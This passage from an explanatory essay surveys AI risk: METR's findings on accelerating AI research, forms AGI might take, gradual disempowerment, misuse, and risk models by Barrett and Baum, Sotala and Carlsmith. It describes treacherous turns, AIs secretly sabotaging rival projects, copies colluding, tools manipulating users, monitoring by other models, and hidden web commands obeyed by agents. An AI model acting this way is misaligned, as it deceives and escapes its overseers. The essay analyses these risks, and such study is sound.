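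Progress in 2025 ran at roughly two-thirds of the story's pace, according to its authors' own check. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the pace of AI research was several months ahead of the story. In the story, the superhuman coder doesn't arrive until March 2027, and the disasters come later. The agreement so far therefore supports the story's account of research speed, but offers little support for its account of Agent-4's goals.

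### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the main evidence that progress has sped up. Its team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. During the review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

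METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The public evidence is mostly an index that combines many test scores into one number. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

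The effect on researchers must be larger than the effect on progress, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Capabilities come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight:

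Progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

Making progress 2.5 times as fast on the same chips would take about six times as much labour (2.5²). Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

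By the same formula, labour would need to have risen only about threefold if experimental compute had also doubled. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The redacted figures might settle the point, but the public can't see them.

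Other measurements also suggest large gains in labour, though none measures a whole company's progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) calculates in an analysis for METR that the increase implies researchers were more than twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

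A small experiment avoids some of these assumptions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used a randomly assigned Anthropic model to speed up the same program, which adapts AI models. Those with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold difference is between two AI models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

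Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra reports that in early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Meeting the threshold doesn't mean that its current models are catastrophically dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

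### What TasteVal measures

An AI that writes code quickly must still choose which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* tests this skill by dividing the work between two AI systems. One proposes experiments and interprets the results, and the other writes the code and runs the experiments. The second system stays the same throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to take the first role under the same conditions. The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts, and each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

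The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, which means roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The quality of the models' final answers doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Both results come from the same runs, so the models have become much quicker at reaching good answers without a matching improvement in their final answers. Efficiency matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion because computing time is scarce, but a lab also needs answers that its rivals haven't found.

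Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 answers that models had chosen to submit, and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so the result partly reflects the tasks. The models had some weaknesses that the experts did not. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

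The tasks are also tidier than real research. When the testers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved. *TasteVal* also gives the model a problem, whereas a researcher has to choose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

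### Why this is not yet an intelligence explosion

AI progress can accelerate without an intelligence explosion. A good new method could double the pace once. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In an intelligence explosion, each gain in speed would also have to help produce the next, with returns high enough to keep the process going.

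People concluded from METR's assessment that full automation of AI research will come sooner and that an explosion will follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the first conclusion clear but the evidence for the second weaker. More capable AI has supplied much more research labour than Davidson expected, and a shortage of computing power has not yet prevented a doubling of the pace of progress, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

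Some economists have tried to calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to sustain itself. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, which Jaffe and Sherburn describe, each extra point on a general index of AI capability has to raise effective research effort by about 17%. The economists estimated the actual effect at about 9%. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

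The 9% estimate leaves out improvements in choosing experiments. Adding the *TasteVal* trend could make the loop self-sustaining, but only if AI directed every experiment and the lab spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under optimistic assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Anthropic is some way from handing all its research to AI. By its own count, AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

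Forecasts change a lot with the assumed speed of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the *AI 2027* team's newer model, the estimated chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the trend continues and that skills they didn't test improve just as fast.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

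## What could go wrong if AGI is not a single agent?

Bostrom's takeover scenario requires a machine that has its own aims and remains a single agent while pursuing them, however fast AI improves. Researchers have described several forms of AGI that might lack one or both features. Most of these make a takeover harder, but people could still use them to do terrible things or slowly hand over every important decision to them.

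### Tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it does not try to maximise any "utility". It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that an AGI with goals of its own would be dangerous, but he thought nobody needed to build one.

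A tool AGI could work the same way on harder problems. A scientist who asked it for a malaria drug might get a ranked list of molecules, with reasons, and then choose which to make. Such a tool would have nothing to hide, so the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario would not happen.

The usual reply is that people would turn tools into agents. An autopilot that only gave advice would be much less useful than one that flies the plane, and a trading program that waited for approval would lose to a faster rival. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) also describes strong incentives to build agents. The conversion could be easy, because a short program could repeatedly get the best next step from the tool, carry it out and feed back the result. A company with a safe tool AGI would therefore have to stop its customers from doing this.

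A system might also influence the world only by answering questions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that such a system could make its job easier by manipulating users into asking easy questions, or by making the world more predictable. Suppose developers reward a program for accurately forecasting the wheat price, and traders act on its published forecasts. A forecast that causes the price it predicts earns the same reward as one that would have been right anyway. Training could then favour forecasts that move the market, although nobody gave the program that goal. Developers who anticipated this problem could reduce it by scoring only forecasts they had kept secret.

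### Services

Karnofsky proposed how people should build AGI, while Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also predicted how it would arrive. He objected that most studies of superintelligence assume the AI acts as the mind of a rational agent, a model that scholars first developed as an idealised picture of human decision makers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, summarise his view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one agent.

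For example, one service might design a vaccine, another predict its side effects and a third plan the trial. Each would stop once it had delivered its result. Together they could do what people expect of an AGI, although none would have a goal that outlasted its task.

If AI research is itself a collection of services, the gains are likely to spread across the economy, as Hanson expected, so no single system becomes far more capable than the others. Covert preparation also becomes harder, because no service needs information about the whole plan.

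A customer could order the parts of a weapon from several AI services, none of which would see what the parts were for. Services could also cause accidents through the way they interact, even if each does its assigned task. If developers train a service that designs vaccines to satisfy another that predicts side effects, the first may learn to produce designs that the second wrongly rates as safe. Patients would then get a harmful vaccine unless somebody tested it independently.

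### Open-ended minds

Goertzel objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had the wrong picture of a mind. In *Superintelligence*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he says that they treat intelligent systems as reward maximisers and then mistake the dangers of one way of building AI for dangers of AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind organises itself and keeps outgrowing its earlier aims as it interacts with a changing environment.

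Goertzel expected human-level AGI within one or two decades and thought machines could surpass people as far as people surpass mice. But he complained that people often discussed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments as if they had shown terrible outcomes to be likely, when they had shown only that such outcomes were possible.

An open-ended mind would have less reason to protect its current goals, so it might not pursue a goal like making paperclips until they filled the world. But a mind that keeps changing its goals could also drop the ones that made it safe, so its past good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it will behave in the future.

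Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a related possibility, an AGI that runs on many competing rules of thumb learned in training. They accept that such a system might seek power less relentlessly than a pure maximiser. However, an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and a system that plans can notice that power is useful. People are not consistent maximisers either, and many would plausibly take control of the world if they could do it safely. This is a good reply to the claim that inconsistency is enough to make a machine safe, but it doesn't show how often such a machine would try to take over.

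### Language agents

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents lower the risk of catastrophe. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences, which a language model uses to choose the next action. Developers can tell such an agent what they want in words, instead of designing a reward and hoping the agent learns the intended goal from it. They can also read its plans, which would make it much harder for the agent to prepare in secret.

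The argument works best if the sentences control what the agent does. But developers also shape the language model through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The agent may therefore have tendencies that are not in its written goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that it is uncertain how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation.

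Developers also can't have people read everything that millions of agents write, so other AI systems have to do much of the checking. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives an example of how much a single model can write. An OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to more than 45,000 words, which would take a person about three hours to read.

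Barak thinks this can work because the misalignment of current models is "bounded". In his view, a model may take a shortcut or break a common-sense rule to finish a job, but it doesn't secretly pursue something else while pretending to work. If he is right, a second model told to monitor the first shares no secret goal with it that would lead to a cover-up. Barak calls this his impression, doesn't try to prove it, and accepts that more capable models might start to scheme.

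Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is still a reason to prefer agents that plan in words, but a weaker one than it was in 2023. Language agents also have a weakness that simpler programs lack. Their instructions come in the same form as everything else they read, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page and an agent may obey it.

### Many systems acting together

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and has a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. Together they can write a report that none of them could have written alone.

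They expect AI to develop this way because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheap specialist is often good enough. Shared technical standards already make it easier for agents to find each other and exchange work. A patchwork could grow slowly as agents acquire skills, or appear suddenly when someone releases a program that is much better at dividing up jobs. It might include people, whom the agents would hire for narrow tasks such as handling physical objects.

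The team in Bostrom's scenario can at least test its AI before releasing it, but nobody would launch a patchwork AGI, so it might arrive unnoticed. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly do what none of their members can do alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

One premise of the December 2025 paper was that no single model came close to having all the abilities an AGI needs. GPT-6 Astra has since put that in doubt, so a single model may become an AGI before a group does. The dangers of a group would remain even if some of its members were AGIs themselves.

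A patchwork of agents would be less able than a single system to keep a plan secret and act on it, but agents may coordinate without a plan. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. When many agents contribute to some harm, it is also difficult to tell which agent or owner is responsible. Many of the agents may be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. But that would also make it easier for them to work together against people, as the copies of Sable do.

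The proposed solution is to have agents trade with each other inside a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit before taking on risky work. Circuit breakers would halt trading when activity looked dangerous. These market rules form one of four layers of defence, along with safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and regulation. If each layer stops 90% of harmful actions and the layers fail independently, only one harmful action in 10,000 gets through, but if they all fail on the same actions, one in ten does.

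Tomašev and colleagues think such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. That seems right for agents that stay in the market. But agents are useful because they can affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so can also let them cause harm there.

### Failure by many small steps

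Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes two scenarios in which no single AI takes over. In the first, which is gradual, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Trial and error can show what will persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether the candidate would help create the kind of society that voter wants. Christiano argues that AI would make this problem worse because it makes trial and error far more powerful, and so helps most with goals that people can measure quickly.

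People would correct the worst measures for a while, but eventually the economy would become too complicated for them, and they would need AI to choose the corrections too. Investors in very profitable companies might try to use their money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

In the second story, training produces systems that seek influence. Developers try out a huge number of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He expects them to be useful at first, since that is how they would gain money and trust.

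In Christiano's scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures strain other systems, which also fail. At some point the damage is so great that people could not recover, and systems that had been cooperating now have more to gain by seizing what they can. They don't need a common plan or a leader, because the same crisis has changed all their incentives. People could lose control to AI agents this way without any one system having a decisive lead. Christiano adds that if companies fix small failures promptly, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them.

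### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. AI could make that work and thought unnecessary, and people would then have much less power to steer these systems.

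In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, less income goes to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide. Young people also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which makes them easier to replace.

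Rising wages could be a misleading early sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before it is complete. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and spread ideas, so harmful ideas may no longer need healthy human followers. A small example is Sydney, the emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on text that included this material.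 Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A ruler who treats them too badly risks a revolt, or soldiers who refuse to shoot. Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of a few important groups and ignore many others. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would need its citizens even less.

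To protect people from the economy, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They think extinction could follow if people lost access to enough resources, though they explain much more about how people would lose influence than about how everyone would die.

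### Accumulated damage

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a society that may go on running very well without people.

Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and fake material is so common that public debate is almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the AI systems has to be an AGI, so this pathway hardly depends on what form AGI takes.

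Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and she cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered.

How much damage accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to society every year, and people repair a fifth of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 units. If people repair only a tenth, it levels off at 100. A society that collapses at 80 would survive in the first case but not in the second.

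*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique, is mainly about this repair. It argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes things worse but none that would slow the process down. People in their scenarios do little to resist the slide towards catastrophe, whereas in the past people have organised, resisted and changed how they used new technologies.

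This is a strong objection to any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it is not quite fair to either paper. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society gets worse at correcting itself. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but they fear that AI would help governments predict and stop them. The outcome depends on whether people resist while strikes and votes still work. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of superintelligence alone might cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

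### An AGI that obeys

People can't rely on an AGI to carry out a long plan unless they can control it. A perfectly obedient AGI would do whatever its operators wanted, including helping them seize a country. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore argue that work to prevent an AI takeover can make misuse by people more likely.

A simple formula shows when this matters:

Risk = m × t + (1 − m) × u

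Here m is the chance that an AGI is misaligned, t is the chance that a misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe, and u is the chance that people use an aligned AGI to cause a catastrophe. Suppose t is 50% and u is 10%.

| Chance of misalignment | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

With these invented numbers, better alignment makes misuse more likely but cuts the total risk nearly in half. Better alignment would increase the total only if u were larger than t. The formula also treats alignment as all or nothing, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that it comes in degrees. An AGI might be obedient enough for a criminal to use but still be unsafe.

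Even if developers ended the conflict by aligning an AGI with the interests of everyone it could affect, whoever controls the model could still change it. Companies train models on human feedback to make them helpful and harmless, but someone else can use the same method to train a model for harmful purposes. A small amount of further training can also remove many of the safeguards.

Making an AGI less of an agent doesn't solve this problem either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that it lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, because a system without goals has no goal that would make it resist a bad order. For example, Karnofsky's tool would have no goals to pursue against its makers' wishes, but it also couldn't refuse a dictator's orders.

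Barak worries about governments in particular, because AIs working as officials would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if told to go after the government's opponents. But he doesn't want AI to prevent abuses on its own initiative, partly because an AI in a classified setting would rarely know enough to judge what was going on. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens powerful AI so that they can watch the government.

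Some measures reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend slowing the race between developers, requiring outside experts to assess models before release, and making companies liable for harm. They are less sure about releasing models for anyone to download, because it gives criminals more opportunities but also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few people to control the technology.

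### Barak's families of bad outcomes

Barak's essay imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly by 2030, or perhaps 2040, and asks what happened. He groups the possibilities into five families, which can overlap:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
- Misaligned AI disempowers people or does them mass harm.
- A few people gain control of a democracy, through extreme wealth or by turning it into an authoritarian state.
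- AI shifts the balance of power between countries towards authoritarian ones.
- Several problems combine into what he calls a "hot mess", with no single cause.

Barak thinks the hot mess is the most likely reason if things go badly. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and oppose new data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The US government restricts new models to national security and to research inside the AI companies, and China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and attacks first.

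The government in this story makes things worse while trying to prevent misuse. Barak argues that restricting access to AI can keep it away from terrorists, but also concentrates power and leaves fewer outsiders able to notice problems. He therefore wants narrow restrictions for specific dangers, along with better defences. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but he is less sure about biological weapons. Overall, he thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.

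The war at the end of his example could begin without any kind of AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat preventive war as a separate danger because a country might attack a rival just because it believed AGI would let the rival dominate it. They list this danger alongside takeover, misuse, accumulated damage and gradual loss of control. They point out that the five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

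### Which dangers recur

The table compares the forms of AGI with four pathways. "Accident" means harm that neither a person nor an AI was trying to cause.

| Form | Takeover by AI | Misuse by people | Gradual disempowerment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes, as in Bostrom's scenario | Yes, if it obeys them | Yes, if no takeover comes first | Yes |
| Tools | Only if someone turns them into agents | Yes, and a tool can't choose to refuse | Yes, if people always follow their advice | Bad advice that people trust |
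| Services | Only if someone combines them into an agent | Yes, by ordering harmful work in pieces | Yes | Errors that pass between services |
| Open-ended mind | Possible, but hard to predict | Less reliable, because its aims may change | Yes | Unexpected changes in behaviour |
| Language agents | Possible, but easier to spot if their plans are honest | Yes, including through hidden commands | Yes | Mistaken actions at high speed |
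| Patchwork | Possible through collusion | Yes, and hard to trace | Yes | Failures that spread from agent to agent |

Takeover risk depends on the form of AGI more than the other risks do. Gradual disempowerment appears in every row because it requires only that AI replace people cheaply, and a collection of services that follow instructions could do that just as well as a single agent. Misuse and accidents also recur, although an accident would usually have to cause further failures to threaten humanity as a whole.

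## How have researchers mapped the pathways and put numbers on them?

Listing the dangers of AGI doesn't show how they connect or how likely each one is, so AI researchers have borrowed the fault tree, a diagram that nuclear engineers use to trace a reactor failure back to combinations of causes. They have also followed single chains of causes from start to finish, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in an argument.

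### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the outcome people want to prevent, the "top event", and works down to its causes. The levels are joined by logic gates, either an AND gate, where every cause below must happen to produce the event above, or an OR gate, where any one cause is enough. For example, a serious kitchen fire might require that the oil ignites AND that nobody is there to put it out. The oil might ignite because the cook left the burner on high OR because a thermostat stuck.

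If the causes are independent and have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the probability of the event above is:

AND: p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × …

OR: 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × …

Two causes with a 50% chance each therefore give 25% through an AND gate and 75% through an OR gate.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a story much like Bostrom's. Their top event is a major global catastrophe that a superintelligence causes after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

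- An AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Further down, the tree allows for several kinds of seed AI. One is a copy of a whole human brain, which would require people to scan a brain, model it digitally and run the model. The seed AI could also be an AGI, possibly one that emerges from a network of AIs, or a system that is worse than people at most things but very good at AI research. The tree therefore doesn't depend much on how people build the first machine. But every branch leads through self-improvement to a decisive advantage, so the tree leaves out gradual disempowerment and a dictator with an obedient AI.

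The choice between an OR gate and an AND gate can matter more than the numbers. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's takeoff fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence. But in the next sentence they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. The second version makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays confined has not taken over. If each safeguard independently had a 50% chance of failing, the first version would give a 75% chance of failure and the second 25%.

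Elsewhere they mark the uncertainty openly, with gates labelled "AND/OR?". One of these joins four kinds of protection that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes, openness to correction during takeoff, and any other measure. Any one of them might be enough to prevent disaster, or the AI might need all four. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be 6% in the first case, where all four must fail, and 94% in the second, where a single failure is fatal. Knowing exactly how often each protection fails would therefore be of little use without knowing how they combine.

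Barrett and Baum used the tree to show where people could intervene. For instance, they connected review boards separately to each way of building a seed AI, because a board might easily stop a large dedicated project but have little influence over a network that grew out of the internet. They did not estimate probabilities, because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research.

### Many routes to the same outcome

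In 2018 the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that the usual takeover story was too narrow. He proposed thinking about disjunctive scenarios, which have the form "A or B or C could happen, and any of them would be bad". His scenarios combine different answers to five questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How much power does the AI gain? | Enough to dominate the world, or only enough to cause a global catastrophe |
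| When does it turn on people? | Once it is likely to win, or earlier |
| Where does its power come from? | An intelligence explosion, a few crucial skills, or a gradual transfer from people |
| How does it become autonomous? | It escapes, its owners release it, or it stays confined while people follow its advice |
| How many AIs are there? | One or several |

An AI with a few crucial skills might be dangerous without being superintelligent. Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI would have to be at any of these to be dangerous depends on how well people can defend themselves.

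An AI also might not need to escape. Its owners could release it to make money, to keep up with competitors, for ethical reasons, or because they were confident it was safe. Criminals or terrorists could release it for their own ends, and someone close to death might take the risk in desperation. In one of Sotala's examples, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that stays officially confined. The company becomes increasingly powerful, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages rival projects.

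An AI can have reason to attack sooner if it has rivals. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI waits until it is strong enough to win. But if several AIs are preparing to take over, each risks another moving first. An AI with a 5% chance of success today might attack if it expected only a 2% chance next year. Sotala calls one such scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which badly aligned prototypes do catastrophic damage before people contain them. People would at least learn that AIs can turn on them, which they might not learn from a single patient AI until it was too late.

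This approach avoids resting the argument on one detailed story, which is less likely to be true than a general claim. But the number of routes is a poor measure of the total risk. The answers in the table can be combined in 72 ways, and some of the combinations hardly make sense. Many of the rest might depend on the same skill, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers. If so, better computer security would block many routes at once.

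### From hazard to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from hazard to event to consequences. Two are attacks people carry out with AI's help, one with weapons of mass destruction and the other over computer networks. The others are sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and international conflict.

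In the sudden pathway, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its creation of biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes these steps from a work of fiction and acknowledges that some readers may find them unrealistic. The pathway doesn't explain how a computer program would gain access to a laboratory or a drone factory. It also goes from weapons to extinction in one step, though killing everyone would be a separate problem, which RAND researchers have studied.

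Chin compares this pathway with the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. The comparison shows how quickly a government can lose power. But the Chilean armed forces already had soldiers and weapons, whereas an AI would first have to acquire them, and the pathway includes very little detail on how it would do so.

The gradual pathway is a short version of gradual disempowerment, in which AIs displace human labour and people lose their autonomy and the income they need to survive. These links are easier to study because economists can measure jobs and wages. The weakest link is between losing work and being unable to survive, since the state could replace lost wages. Chin recommends that society meet people's needs but doesn't model what would stop it from doing so.

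The historical comparison is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the US stock market. It shows that a technology can spread over many years and then fail within minutes. But the market rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is poor evidence for a permanent loss of control.

Chin's pathway for a biological attack is more convincing than either of these. A developer releases a tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release one. People have carried out similar attacks without AI, such as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Researchers can therefore ask how much easier AI would make each step. They can't make this comparison for a takeover by a superintelligence, because none has happened. Chin notes that each pathway shows only one possible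 scenario and that none has a probability assigned to it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assigned a probability to each of his argument's six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
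|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
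| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument concerns a kind of AI that is narrower than AGI in some ways. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain by having power over people. The argument needs this last property because it relies on instrumental convergence, and an AI has to see that power would be useful before it has a reason to seek it.

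His estimates therefore already reflect a view about the form AI will take. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful. Collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks instead, much as Drexler expected. A reader who finds Drexler's account very likely should give this premise a much lower probability.

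The fifth premise requires a big jump from $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith points out is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, to the disempowerment of humanity. The sixth premise depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume for their model that losing control to an AI is not catastrophic in itself, whereas Carlsmith thinks it very probably would be.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises' probabilities he had changed. Anyone who now takes the first two premises for granted gets 9.9% by multiplying his original figures for the other four. Faster progress in AI could therefore account for most of such an increase, without any more pessimism about controlling the systems.

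Carlsmith calls his numbers "highly-unstable" and gives two general reasons to distrust them. His argument describes a very specific future, and such predictions usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

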